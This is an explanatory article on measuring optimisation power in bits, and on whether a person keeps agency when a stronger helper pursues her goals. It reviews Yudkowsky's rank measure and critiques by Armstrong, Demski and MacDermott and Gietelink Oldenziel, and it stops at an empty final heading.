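# Optimisation power, and whether a weaker agent keeps its agency beside a stronger one

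## The question and the ideas it rests on

Optimisation power is an agent's ability to steer events towards outcomes it ranks highly among those possible. Some agents have far more of it than others. When a strong agent uses its power to help a weak one, the weak one may get everything it hoped for while doing little to bring it about.

A familiar example is a parent who arranges a child's success. Suppose a daughter wants to become an architect, and her rich, well-connected parent wants the same for her. The parent hires tutors before her exams, pays for a good university and calls an old friend who runs the firm she admires. At thirty she has the job she always wanted, and she worked for it. But if she had worked half as hard, the parent would have hired twice as many tutors, and if she had done badly at the interview, the friend would have given her a job anyway. It is then hard to name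 anything about her career that her own efforts determined.

No actual parent has that much control. Parents misjudge their children and old friends retire, so the child still decides a good deal, whether the parent likes it or not. The difficulty grows with the gap in ability. If someone far more capable than you wants the same things for you that you do, and acts to bring them about, what do you still control?

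### Two posts by Yudkowsky

The question in this form comes from two blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (October 2008), he proposed measuring an agent's optimisation power by the share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one it got. The smaller the share, the greater the power, which he expressed in bits. A high figure means that the result would be very surprising if nobody had been steering. He offered the measure as an aid to thinking and granted that nobody can calculate the exact number for most real problems.

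In *Free to Optimize* (January 2009) he turned to what happens when two agents steer the same future. He defined living by your own strength as steering your own future while partly understanding what your actions lead to, and help as another agent steering that future in roughly the same direction. He argued that people may reasonably want to limit such help, even when it comes from a well-meaning superintelligent machine.

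The second post belongs to a series called Fun Theory, about what would make a future worth living in once people had the power to arrange it. The *Original Sequences* index lists it directly after *Living By Your Own Strength* (December 2008), where Yudkowsky laments how much modern people rely on tools that they do not understand and could not make. The later post adds a helper with its own view of how your life should go, which may already have made decisions that a tool would leave to its owner.

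Yudkowsky saw two dangers in strong help. The first is that it can remove the links between a person's choices and the good outcome. The second is that people can come to see the help as so reliable that they stop trying. His example is a child with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund, who still has plenty to do but not enough reason to do it. He said this can be observed in some families, but that plenty of over-helped children turn out fine. The second danger is psychological, and experiments can provide evidence about it. The first would remain even if the person worked extremely hard, because it concerns what their work causes.

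The helper might avoid the loss of motivation by pretending that no rescue will come and then rescuing people anyway. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence could perhaps manage this, but he still rejected the idea. He argued that people can want to actually steer their lives, just as they can want to love a real person and not a puppet good enough to fool them. The philosopher Toby Ord asked in the comments whether this meant that someone could be in the same brain state in two situations and yet have different amounts of fun. Yudkowsky accepted that consequence, since he was using "fun" to mean what is worth having, not to describe the neurology of pleasure. A reader who thinks that only experiences make a life go well will disagree with him here, and will care about steering only for its effects on how people feel.

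### Outcomes, preferences and defaults

An *outcome* is a way things could turn out, described as finely as the problem requires. The daughter's problem needs only three: a post at the firm she admires, a post at another firm, and no work as an architect. A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from best to worst, with ties allowed, and hers ranks these three in the order listed. The ordering contains no information about how much better one outcome is than another, so nobody could tell from it whether she considers the other firm nearly as good as the first or barely better than no architectural work.

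A *utility function* represents how strongly she prefers one outcome to another. Suppose she assigns 10 to the admired firm, 2 to the other firm and 0 to no work. The other firm offers her a job, and she can accept it or hold out for an even chance between the admired firm and no work. Holding out is worth 5 to her on average (half of 10 plus half of 0), which is more than 2, so she holds out. She would make the same choice if all three values were doubled and then increased by three, because only the relative sizes of the gaps between them matter. Here, the gap between the admired firm and the other firm is four times the gap between the other firm and no work.

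If the parent ranks the three outcomes exactly as she does, but values them at 10, 9 and 0, the parent would take the safe offer, because its value of 9 is higher than the gamble's expected value of 5. So "wanting what you want" can mean sharing your ordering of outcomes or, more strongly, sharing your utility function. A helper who shares only the ordering may steer you away from a gamble you would have taken. Yudkowsky's 2008 measure needs only the ordering. He noted that someone who also knows the utility function can grade a plan too, by how improbably good its expected results are among all possible plans.

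To judge how much an agent has steered, you also need to know what would probably have happened if it had not acted. The *default distribution* gives the probability of each outcome in that case. In Yudkowsky's example, a switch decides whether the world survives. You cannot see how it is set, so each position has a default probability of one half. Forcing the switch into the position that saves the world counts as one bit, because each bit represents a halving of probability.

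The default is easy to state for one agent and one switch, but adding a helper creates two candidates, and much of the disagreement about strong help begins with the choice between them. Yudkowsky's own wording describes a world with no optimisation at all. In that world a daughter who sits idle has almost no chance of the post at the admired firm, so getting it looks like a considerable feat. The other default removes only the daughter's efforts and leaves her devoted parent in place. She would then get the post anyway, so the same career, with the same late nights behind it, scores almost nothing.

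*Counterfactual dependence* is the related idea that an outcome depends on your choice if it would have been different had you chosen differently. For example, if the lights at a pedestrian crossing run on a timer and the button isn't connected, you may press the button and get to cross, but you would have been able to cross without pressing it. The default distribution covers only the comparison with the agent doing nothing, while counterfactual dependence considers every choice the agent could have made.

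The idea is harder to apply to helpers than to buttons, because a helper responds to what the person does. The daughter's work matters a great deal if we assume that the parent would have done the same had she worked less, but hardly at all if we assume that the parent would have done more to make up for it. Yudkowsky illustrates this ambiguity with an imaginary machine that tops up a person's earnings to a million dollars.

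### Optimising processes and agents

A ball released anywhere on the side of a valley comes to rest at the bottom, and it usually still gets there if you knock it on the way down. This makes the ball and valley an optimising system, which Alex Flint defined in *The ground of optimization* (2020) as a physical process in which some part of the world moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations, from a broad range of starting points and despite disturbances. Flint looks at the system as a whole and does not posit a separate mind that does the optimising.

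Few people would call the ball an agent. In Dovetail's *Optimization*, a page in his research group's wiki, Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations (the search for a mathematical account of what an agent is), treats an agent as a special type of optimising process, one that is trying to bring the change about. The wiki's page *Agent* lists the parts he thinks an agent must have: a boundary between it and its surroundings, channels through that boundary for taking in information and for acting, and, inside, a model of the world, a representation of what the agent values, and a mechanism, such as planning or search, that uses both to pick an action. He argues that an agent needs the world model because the same action can improve matters in one environment and spoil them in another, so anything that succeeds across many environments must be finding out which one it is in.

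That is an argument from behaviour to inner structure, and Altair does not claim to have proved it. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) poses it as an open problem and describes ways the inference could fail. In a maze without loops, someone who follows the rule "stay against the left wall" will always reach the exit, even without a map or a plan. A gigantic table listing the right response to every possible series of observations would also perform well without planning. Altair acknowledges in *Defining optimization* that researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of an optimising system, and in *About this wiki* he asks readers to treat such statements about agents as his group's opinion. Terminology also varies. Dovetail reserves "optimization power" for optimisation per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics, whereas Yudkowsky's measure does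 not take time into account.

On Flint's definition, the household of parent and daughter is an optimising system, because its state moves towards "daughter employed at the admired firm" from many starting points and recovers from shocks such as a failed exam. But the definition treats the household as a whole, so we can't use it to tell which member did the steering. For that we have to draw a boundary around each of them, as Altair does.

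If a mindless rule can succeed in a simple enough environment, such as the maze, then a person's success is weaker evidence of planning when a helper has made their environment simpler. As the parent gets better at helping, it becomes harder to tell from outside whether the daughter is planning well or drifting.

"Agency" has two senses here that are easy to confuse, and the dispute is about the second. The first is Altair's structural sense. The daughter remains an agent in this sense however much the parent does, because she keeps every part on his list: she still models the world, has values, makes plans and acts on them. The second sense is steering her own future by her own choices, which strong help puts in doubt. Such steering is a relation between her and the world, and it could end without any change inside her.

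### Shared goals and opposed goals

A stronger agent that opposes you is an obvious threat. A developer who wants your house knocked down, and has better lawyers, leaves you with an outcome lower in your own ordering than the one you would have reached if left alone. When the stronger agent shares your goals, there may be no such loss. The daughter has the career she ranked first, and she might well have missed it without the parent, so any complaint she has must be about how the outcome came about.

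Most actual helpers share some but not all of the aims of the person they help, which is why Yudkowsky spoke only of the same *rough* direction. A parent may want the daughter to be an architect and also want her to live nearby. Such cases mix a grievance about strong help with one about differing aims, and it is easy to blame the help for an unnoticed difference of aims. A case with no such difference is artificial, but it isolates the grievance about strong help, which is the one in dispute.

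One commenter on *Free to Optimize* suggested that we dislike outside steering because nearly all the capable optimisers our ancestors met were selfish, and anyone who did not resist manipulation would have ended up working for the manipulators. If that is right, the dislike might be a generally useful response that misfires when the stronger agent is a true friend. It might equally be worth keeping, since a preference's origin does not settle whether to act on it. Yudkowsky counted the desire not to be "optimized too hard by an outside agent" as part of human morality, and thought that a well-made helper would have to respect it.

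People give different answers to the question. Some hold that you steer an outcome only to the extent that it would have differed had you chosen differently, so help that fixes the outcome in advance takes away your agency, even if it is meant kindly. Others think you lose nothing important as long as you act for your own reasons and get what you wanted. Yudkowsky tentatively proposed that the stronger agent give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to plan around, and otherwise leave them slack, meaning a part of the outcome that they can still settle for themselves. But in one tradition of political philosophy, slack that someone else could take back at will is not freedom, even if they never take it back. Another proposal is that the stronger agent should try to widen the range of futures that the weaker agent's actions can bring about, and let the weaker agent choose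 among them.

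## Measuring optimisation power by rank

To score an outcome by Yudkowsky's measure, you need the agent's preference ordering and a default distribution. List the outcomes from best to worst and find the one the agent achieved. Then add up the default probabilities of that outcome and of every other outcome at least as good. The total is the chance of doing this well by default. Its logarithm to base 2, with the sign reversed, is the optimisation power in bits:

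optimisation power of x = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

where P stands for probability under the default distribution.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that restates the proposal and compares it with alternatives, gives the example of an agent that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. If all eight are equally likely by default, the chance of doing at least that well is two in eight, or a quarter. A quarter is 1 halved twice, so the agent scores 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, the fourth best 1 bit and the worst 0, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst. Steps nearer the top of the ranking add more bits. Moving from worst to second worst adds about 0.2 bits, while moving from second best to best adds 1 bit.

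Yudkowsky's original version lets you count outcomes when there are finitely many, whereas the 2023 post weights them by default probability even then. Suppose that with no effort of her own and no help from her parent, the daughter who wants to be an architect would have 1 chance in 32 of a post at the firm she admires, 3 in 32 of a post at another firm, and 28 in 32 of no work as an architect. The admired firm then scores 5 bits, because 1/32 is five halvings. The other firm scores 3 bits, because the chance of doing at least that well is 4 in 32, or one in eight. If you only counted outcomes, the admired firm would be the best of three and score 1.6 bits, which would be right only if she had a one in three chance of that post by default.

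Yudkowsky used a logarithm because optimised results are usually so improbable that the raw fractions are unwieldy. His example in *Measuring Optimization Power* is shuffling the letters of a book at random until they make a play as good as Shakespeare's, which would take far more than a trillion attempts. In an earlier post, *Optimization* (September 2008), he noted that 20 bits is enough to hit a one-in-a-million target. He also observed there that a Toyota Corolla contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms and that almost none of their possible arrangements are vehicles. The Corolla is highly optimised because most of the arrangements that do run would suit a driver less well, but it is not optimal because a tiny fraction would be faster, safer and cheaper to run.

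A high score therefore means that an outcome is far above what would have happened by default, but something much better may still have been possible. In this example, neither the daughter nor a parent with limitless money could score more than 5 bits, because no outcome ranks above the admired firm.

The measure needs the default distribution as well as the ordering. Dovetail's wiki page *Order-theoretic optimization* points out that an ordering is enough to tell whether a system is moving upwards, but that telling whether it is optimising more strongly than another system requires something extra, such as probabilities or a utility function. The ordering also has to be consistent. Yudkowsky mentions that in evolution one variant of a gene can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. A population that goes round this cycle isn't moving up any ranking, so he would not call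 it optimisation.

### Actions with uncertain results

The score so far applies to a single outcome, but most actions could lead to several. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores an action by averaging the bits of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given the action. If working hard gives the daughter a one-half chance of the admired firm (5 bits), a one-quarter chance of the other firm (3 bits) and a one-quarter chance of no architectural work (0 bits), it scores ½ × 5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 0 = 3.25 bits. Doing nothing still scores 0.44 bits, because she might get a job by luck.

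Ranking actions by this average can favour one that the agent would reject. With utilities of 10, 2 and 0, the daughter preferred an even chance between the admired firm and no work to a safe offer from the other firm. In bits, the gamble averages 2.5 and the safe offer scores 3, which reverses her preference. This happens because averaging treats 5, 3 and 0 bits as if they were her utilities, when they only reflect how likely each outcome was by default.

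Yudkowsky's way of grading plans avoids this because it compares their expected utilities. If only one in sixteen of the daughter's possible plans is, in her own judgement, as good as holding out for the admired firm, holding out scores 4 bits. The score stays the same even if she is unlucky and ends up with no work.

The result depends on whose probabilities you use. Yudkowsky warned in *Optimization* that if the planner understands the situation better than you do, you will underestimate its plans. The main sign would be that the planner keeps doing better on average than you expected. If the parent advises the daughter to turn down a firm that looks sound to everyone else, the advice will score badly until the firm goes bankrupt.

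### Surprise as evidence

Yudkowsky interprets the number as a measure of surprise, and this still applies when you know that an optimiser was present. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explained that the calculation measures how surprised you would have been by the outcome without the optimiser, even though you may not be surprised at all when a known optimiser succeeds.

A high score can be evidence of an optimiser. A 10-bit result has one chance in 1,024 of happening by default. If an optimiser would do that well half the time, the result is 512 times as likely with an optimiser as without one. Someone who started with odds of 100 to 1 against an optimiser should now think the odds are about 5 to 1 in favour.

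The score leaves out the second probability in that comparison, the chance that an optimiser would do this well. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that if you know any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that none was at work, however unlikely the result was by chance. Similarly, if the parent wanted to get the daughter into the admired firm and certainly could have, her job at the other firm suggests that the parent didn't intervene, even though that job scores 3 bits.

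You also need to know what the supposed optimiser wants. If you flip a coin 30 times and then suppose that a mind wanted exactly the string you got, you would credit it with 30 bits of optimisation, whatever the string was. Yudkowsky guards against this by comparing the lengths of messages. Listing the flips takes 30 bits. Claiming that a mind wanted this string makes the message longer, because you have to describe the mind and still spell out the string as its goal. It is worth supposing that there is an optimiser only if describing its goal and its power makes the whole message shorter. You use some of your evidence to infer the goal and some to infer the power, and those inferences must make the rest of the evidence easier to predict.

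A short message isn't sufficient either. If a coin always lands heads, you can describe that without saying that the coin wants to land heads. Yudkowsky thinks talk of goals is useful when you can predict where a process will end up but not how it will get there. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport in a foreign city. You know where the car is going, but not which way it will turn next. LessWrong's wiki entry on optimization, which Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, contrasts this with a ball rolling down a rugged mountain. You can predict the ball's path by following the slope until the ball gets stuck in a pit, but you would be wrong about where it ends up if you assumed it was trying to reach the bottom. He therefore considers the chess program Stockfish more of an optimiser than the ball.

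Flint's ball in a smooth valley does reach the bottom, but by Yudkowsky's test, attributing a goal to it adds nothing to the prediction, since the slope predicts the same result. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the test depends on who is predicting. A mind powerful enough to model a human brain as a machine might not need to think about human goals.

### Entropy and the switch

Yudkowsky also describes his measure in terms of entropy, which here means the amount of uncertainty about the exact state of something. The switch that decides whether the world survives starts with one bit of entropy, and forcing it into the position you want removes that bit. But under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so at least one bit has to go somewhere else, perhaps as a single photon of waste heat radiated into empty space.

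Physically, you have only moved the disorder around, but you care about the switch and not the photon. There is less disorder than before among the things your preferences are about, and Yudkowsky calls this gain *negentropy* relative to a preference ordering. He thinks most of what living things do is put what they care about in order and push the disorder into things that don't matter to them.

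Optimisation works only because preferences are selective. If an agent cared about the exact state of every photon as much as about the switch, any order it created in one place would cause disorder in another that mattered just as much. Yudkowsky concludes that such an agent could never optimise anything.

The switch example also shows that the score has little to do with the stakes. Saving the world scores one bit here, the same as winning a biscuit on a coin toss. The score also depends on the preference ordering used, so the same event scores zero for someone who wanted the world destroyed. If two agents both want the world saved, the event scores one bit under each agent's ordering, no matter which of them moved the switch.

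### Adding bits across problems

Bits from independent problems add, because the probabilities of independent events multiply and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Suppose an agent achieves the best of eight equally likely outcomes on one problem and the second best of eight on another. The default chance of doing that well on both is 1/8 times 1/4, or 1/32, which is 5 bits, with 3 from the first problem and 2 from the second.

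This assumes that "at least as good" means at least as good on each problem separately. But an agent might accept a worse result on one problem in exchange for a better result on the other. If it would be just as happy with second best on the first problem and best on the second, three of the 64 possible pairs are at least as good as the one it got, and its combined score drops from 5 bits to about 4.4.

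The problems must also be independent by default, and the parts of a person's life often aren't. Suppose the daughter has a one in eight chance of a top grade by default, and the admired firm hires only people with top grades, taking one in four of them. The grade scores 3 bits and the job scores 5. Nobody gets the job without the grade, so getting both is as likely as getting the job and also scores 5 bits. Adding the separate scores to make 8 would count the grade twice.

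Suppose a chess program plays a hundred games against an opponent that someone choosing legal moves at random would beat once in 1,024 games. Each win is then worth 10 bits. If the program wins all hundred games, it scores 1,000 bits, although it was no better at chess in the last game than in the first. The total measures how much steering the program has done, so it grows with each win. The average of 10 bits per game is more useful for judging how well the program plays.

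People are unlikely to find the hundredth win as impressive as the first. Yudkowsky discussed this using Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue had to search for good moves in every game, but its programmers only had to write the program once. He observed that once people see that a simple program could produce many solutions, they find those solutions together no more impressive than writing the program. Counting each win separately treats random play as the default, which makes every win extraordinary, but if the default includes a strong program, a hundred wins are roughly what you would expect.

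People tend to judge difficulty from a higher default than random chance. Yudkowsky noted that a solution can seem obvious to a person and still be very hard for a chimpanzee to find. Because the solution comes to mind without noticeable effort, it seems likely to happen anyway, and we give little credit for it. If the daughter's muscles moved at random, she would almost never reach the right office for her interview, but nobody gives her credit for catching the bus. He thought this was one reason why people in 2008 could say that AI had made no progress. Machines looked stupid because they failed at things people found obvious, even when they did other things that random search would never achieve.

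### Power, intelligence and speed

Yudkowsky distinguishes optimisation power from intelligence, which he defines as "efficient cross-domain optimization". *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* explains the two qualifications. "Cross-domain" refers to the breadth of what an optimiser can do. Deep Blue could steer a chessboard towards a win against Kasparov's resistance, but it could do nothing else. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, while a human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Natural selection also has this breadth, since it produced the bees and the beavers. "Efficient" distinguishes the engineer from natural selection, which is far slower and uses far more computation.

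In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested accounting for efficiency by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. He recalled a senior AI researcher proposing to measure a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky thought this was backwards, because these are resources the system uses. If two programs find equally good solutions and one needs half the memory, that program is more intelligent.

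He treated the measure as an ideal, like the rules of probability, which describe perfect reasoning even though nobody can fully apply them. In the 2013 paper he added that the share of outcomes a process can beat doesn't correspond very directly to most of what we can observe in history. He suggested that quantities closer to the historical record might be more useful for studying how fast machine intelligence could grow.

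One early commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals, and asked how intelligence differs from them. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with a number of bits in an arbitrary domain. The parent, for example, may be no cleverer than the daughter, but money and an old friend at the firm can still make the parent a much stronger agent. The daughter would not necessarily close the gap by improving her own judgement.

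The parent may also be faster, which matters if optimisation power is a rate, as Dovetail treats it. The group reserves the phrase "bit of optimization" for changes measured by their improbability. Suppose ten years of study would raise the daughter's chances of getting the post by enough to count as 5 bits, and the parent could secure the same post with one phone call. Yudkowsky's measure gives each of them 5 bits for the result, if each acts without the other. On Dovetail's usage, the parent has far more power because the call takes only an afternoon.

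## Objections to the rank measure, and its rivals

### Gains of different sizes

The rank measure records the order of outcomes but not how much they differ in value, so two adjacent outcomes may be worth almost the same or vastly different amounts. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, complained in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) that Yudkowsky's score reflects how hard a solution is to find and not how good it is. He wrote that we have no reason to fear an AI whose plan is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better.

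One commenter thought this was a virtue. Suppose every solution to a problem has a value between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimisation gets you to 0.99, and another hundred bits can add no more than 0.01. It is useful to know that the problem itself leaves so little room for improvement.

This reply works for single outcomes, since you can always report the value next to the score. It doesn't help with gambles, which Armstrong took up in June 2012. Suppose there are eight equally likely states, numbered 0 to 7 from worst to best. State 4 scores 1 bit, state 6 scores 2 and state 7 scores 3. An even gamble between states 4 and 7 averages 2 bits, the same as getting state 6 for certain. If the value of state 7 rises to ten trillion, the gamble becomes far better than state 6. If the value of state 6 then rises to ten trillion minus one, state 6 becomes far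 better than the gamble. Neither change affects the order of the states, so both options still score 2 bits.

Armstrong also tried treating every possible gamble as a separate outcome, with the default probability spread evenly over all of them. Getting state 7 for certain is then one point among infinitely many, so it has probability zero and scores infinitely many bits. If a gamble's score were still the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' scores, even a one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of state 7, with the worst state otherwise, would score higher than getting state 6 for certain.

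Altair accepts that the measure lacks this information but denies that it needs it. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he argued that optimisation is only the movement of a state up an ordering, and that utility functions belong to agents, who need them to choose between uncertain results. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their parameters in the direction that reduces error, never has to make such a choice.

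That may well be right for gradient descent. But the daughter who wants to be an architect and her parent are both agents who face gambles, so Armstrong's objection still applies to them.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried to repair the measure by taking utilities into account. Its version measures each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome, then calculates the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The daughter's three outcomes have utilities of 10, 2 and 0, and with no effort from anybody their chances are 1, 3 and 28 in 32. The admired firm contributes 10/32 to the expected utility and the other firm 6/32. The admired firm's share is therefore 10/16, which comes to 0.68 bits.

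The repair is fragile because its scores depend on outcomes that can't happen. If we add an impossible outcome, such as life imprisonment, with a utility of −1,000, the admired firm's score jumps from 0.68 bits to almost 5, although nothing in the daughter's life has changed. The post mentions this weakness but gets its direction wrong. It warns that an impossible disaster could push scores as low as you like, but under its own formula, every score gets closer to the rank measure's as the imaginary disaster gets worse.

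### Effort and the size of the search

The rank measure also ignores the resources an agent uses to reach a result. A critic in the comments on *How to measure optimisation power* said that it gives the top score even to a brain-dead algorithm such as exhaustive search, which always finds the best possibility eventually because it tries them all. A defender replied that the measure scores the outcome an agent actually achieves. In the defender's example, somebody will smash an AI in a year unless it produces something, and the AI scores zero if it spends that year on exhaustive search.

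The critic mostly conceded, but pointed out that ten minutes and ten years of search will get different scores, so somebody has to specify the limits. The defender responded by scoring the whole system, including its hardware and power supply, and gave up on scoring an algorithm in the abstract. This suits the question about strong help quite well, because the parent's money and friends are part of what makes the parent powerful.

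A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* raised a harder case, with two tasks that each require ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form a sound file of a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success scores lower, yet this task looks much harder because a few lines of code can solve the first.

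Yudkowsky replied that the short program is another solution people think is too obvious to deserve credit. Somebody who could only submit strings and be told "pass" or "fail" would find the song easier. He wanted to keep optimisation power simple and build a separate notion of impressiveness on top of it.

His reply has less force against an example from the comments on *How to measure optimisation power*, which compares two tasks. The first is to find the number that, added to a given number, makes a given total. The second is to find the combination of trues and falses that makes a long logical formula true. You can set up the tasks so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, and success then gets the same score. But subtraction solves the first, while nobody knows an efficient method that solves every case of the second. This difference comes from how much computation each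 problem needs, which the bits leave out, and not from how obvious the answer looks to a human.

*What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) made the same complaint about the whole discussion, that it had ignored the well-developed mathematical theory of computational difficulty. Armstrong replied that he still thought optimisation power was a good informal concept, and a better one than "intelligence", as long as nobody took it too literally.

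Another objection is that the score can rise with the number of alternatives even when the decision gets no harder. Tim Tyler, a regular critic of the measure, imagined an agent that has to print a whole number and wants it to be as small as possible. If the printer can handle ten digits, and every number is equally likely by default, printing 0 scores 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, it scores 66 bits.

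The problem here comes from treating every number as equally likely. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave a more absurd example, in which an agent ranks "the laws of physics continue to hold" above a vast number of ways in which they might break. The agent scores very high if we count outcomes, but almost nothing if we weight them by how likely they were to happen anyway. A sensible default distribution answers this objection, but the measure then depends heavily on where that default comes from.

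### Easy acts with splendid results

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* found it strange that the measure depends only on which world you reach and not on how you get there. The commenter's example was two adjacent buttons, one that gives you the best world you can conceive of and one that gives you a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but pressing the first scores far higher.

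A defender can again appeal to the default. If by default nobody presses anything, the best world might have one chance in 2¹⁰⁰, and the press scores 100 bits. If by default somebody presses one of the two buttons at random, the best world has an even chance and the press scores 1 bit. The second figure fits the intuition that pressing the button was easy, because the default already includes the remarkable fact that such a button exists.

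The commenter anticipated this reply and thought that finding the right default was nearly the entire problem. Tacos are easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so a default that made them less likely in the desert would give the right scores. But working out how unlikely a taco is in the desert requires knowing what makes some things hard to get in some places, and the measure was meant to provide roughly that knowledge.

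The measure can also give a powerful agent a low score. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin doesn't land heads on its next toss. Even if the AI vaporises the coin and then encloses a star to power an endless search for proof that the coin is gone, it can score at most about 1 bit, because the goal had about an even chance of being met by luck.

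Bits are therefore a poor way to compare agents with different goals. They measure how well an agent did by its own ranking in the circumstances it was in. Armstrong accepted the dependence on circumstances. He saw nothing wrong with an idiot king scoring higher than a brilliant peasant, because he wanted to know how powerful a system is, not how powerful it might be elsewhere. The parent and the daughter share a ranking, so at least the coin problem doesn't arise between them.

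### Forgetting the agent

Some critics doubt that a default distribution describes anything real. One argued in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that probabilities reflect what an observer doesn't know, so nothing would count as an optimiser to an observer who knew everything.

The reply used the example of a robot that tidies a room. Suppose you think the room has only one chance in 2,048 of being tidy without the robot. If you put the robot in and the room ends up tidy, the robot scores 11 bits. The score compares the actual room with the room as it would have been, and the surer you are that it would have been a mess, the higher the robot scores. If talk of what would have been bothers you, you can set up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without, and compare the results.

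Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, raised a different difficulty in 2023, about how to construct the default. In Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving you to the airport, the default might have the friend turning at random at every junction, which nobody who knows the destination would believe. To construct it, you have to ignore the friend's goal but keep everything else you know, including the streets and the car. Demski suspected that any general procedure for doing this would first have to identify the agent whose goal is to be ignored. He concluded that the measure can be used to check agents you have already found, but not to find them.

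Armstrong described a similar problem in 2012. A full description of a final state of the world includes whether the agent exists. So to say that eight final states were equally likely without the agent, and that the agent then brought about the seventh, you have to match each world without the agent to one that is the same "apart from" the agent. This requires deciding which differences to ignore, and some of the matching worlds are impossible because the agent would never have allowed them.

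Demski's own proposal works with honest beliefs. Alice regards Bob as optimising for a goal if, were she pursuing that goal herself, she would make the same choice as Bob after learning what he chose. The passenger who would take whatever turn her friend takes treats her friend as an optimiser in this sense. This yes-or-no test can also rank people. If Alice would follow Carol's choice rather than Bob's after learning both, she trusts Carol more. Demski had not checked that such rankings are always consistent.

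His test avoids the artificial default, but it can't determine who steered the daughter's career. An observer who wanted her to become an architect might endorse every choice she and her parent made. The test would then count both as good choosers, even if only one person's choices affected her career.

### Six requirements and what they leave

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel (August 2023), takes a more systematic approach. It sets out what a good measure based on utilities should do, then considers which measures could do it. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel hoped to find a counterpart to Claude Shannon's measure of information, which is defined from probabilities but reveals things that aren't obvious from the probabilities alone.

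Their measure, OP(p, q, u), depends on the default distribution p, the distribution q that results from an action, and the utility function u. Below, r is the distribution that results from another action, and u(q) is the expected utility of q.

| Requirement | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | OP is continuous in p, q and u | Tiny changes in probabilities or utilities never make the score jump |
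| Invariance under scaling | OP(p, q, αu) = OP(p, q, u) for α > 0 | Doubling every utility changes nothing |
| Invariance under translation | OP(p, q, u + β) = OP(p, q, u) | Adding three to every utility changes nothing |
| Zero for no change | OP(p, q, u) = 0 if u(q) = u(p) | An action that is no better than the default on average scores zero |
| Strict monotonicity | OP(p, q, u) > OP(p, r, u) if u(q) > u(r) | The action with higher expected utility scores higher |
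| Convex-linearity | OP(p, λq + (1 − λ)r, u) = λOP(p, q, u) + (1 − λ)OP(p, r, u) for λ from 0 to 1 | A mixture of two results scores the matching average of their scores |

The rank measure meets only three of these requirements, the two invariances and convex-linearity. It fails continuity because of ties. Getting into the admired firm scores 5 bits if the daughter prefers it even slightly, but the score drops to 3 bits if she becomes indifferent between the firms. The measure fails the zero requirement because the default scores more than zero, as when the daughter scored 0.44 bits for doing nothing.

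MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel used three equally likely outcomes, with utilities 0, 3 and 4, to show that the rank measure fails monotonicity. One action gives the middle outcome for certain. Its expected utility is 3, and since two of the three outcomes are at least that good, it scores log₂(3/2), about 0.58 bits. Another action gives an even gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Its expected utility is only 2, but it scores higher, at half of log₂ 3, about 0.79 bits.

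They then proved that any measure meeting all six requirements is just expected utility on a new scale. Convex-linearity means that the score of a distribution is the average of scores attached to single outcomes. Call those scores v. Monotonicity means that v ranks every gamble exactly as u does. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their unit and their zero point. The zero requirement then fixes the zero point at the default. What remains is

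OP(p, q, u) = k × (u(q) − u(p))

where k is a positive number that may depend on p and u, and which shrinks to compensate if you scale the utilities up.

For example, you can divide by the gap in utility between two chosen outcomes. The gap between the admired firm and no architectural work is 10, and the daughter's default expected utility is 0.5. The safe offer from the other firm then scores 0.15, and the even gamble on the admired firm scores 0.45. This puts the gamble first, as she does, whereas the rank measure put the offer first.

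This counts as a failure because MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had a seventh, informal requirement, that the measure should be interesting and not weird. It should reveal something that is hard to see by looking at utilities directly, and subtracting the default and choosing a unit doesn't do that. They allowed that k might depend on p and u in some subtle and illuminating way, so they presented the theorem as moderately strong evidence against the project and not as the end of it.

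A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had already suggested replacing bits with a measure linear in utility, such as the number of standard deviations by which an action improves on the default. The daughter's hard work gave her a 50% chance at the admired firm and a 25% chance at the other. Its expected utility is 5.5, about 2.8 standard deviations above doing nothing. This measure is the theorem's formula with a particular k. It introduces no new concept, but it can still be used to compare her options.

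One reader rejected the requirements for the measure. Suppose somebody who only wants money can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. The requirements imply that the robbery takes less optimisation power, and the reader objected that it is harder to pull off. The reply was that we may want to give credit only for useful optimisation, and that a difficult feat isn't very impressive if it gets you little of what you want. The two seem to have disagreed about whether the measure should gauge difficulty or success.

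### The least disturbance

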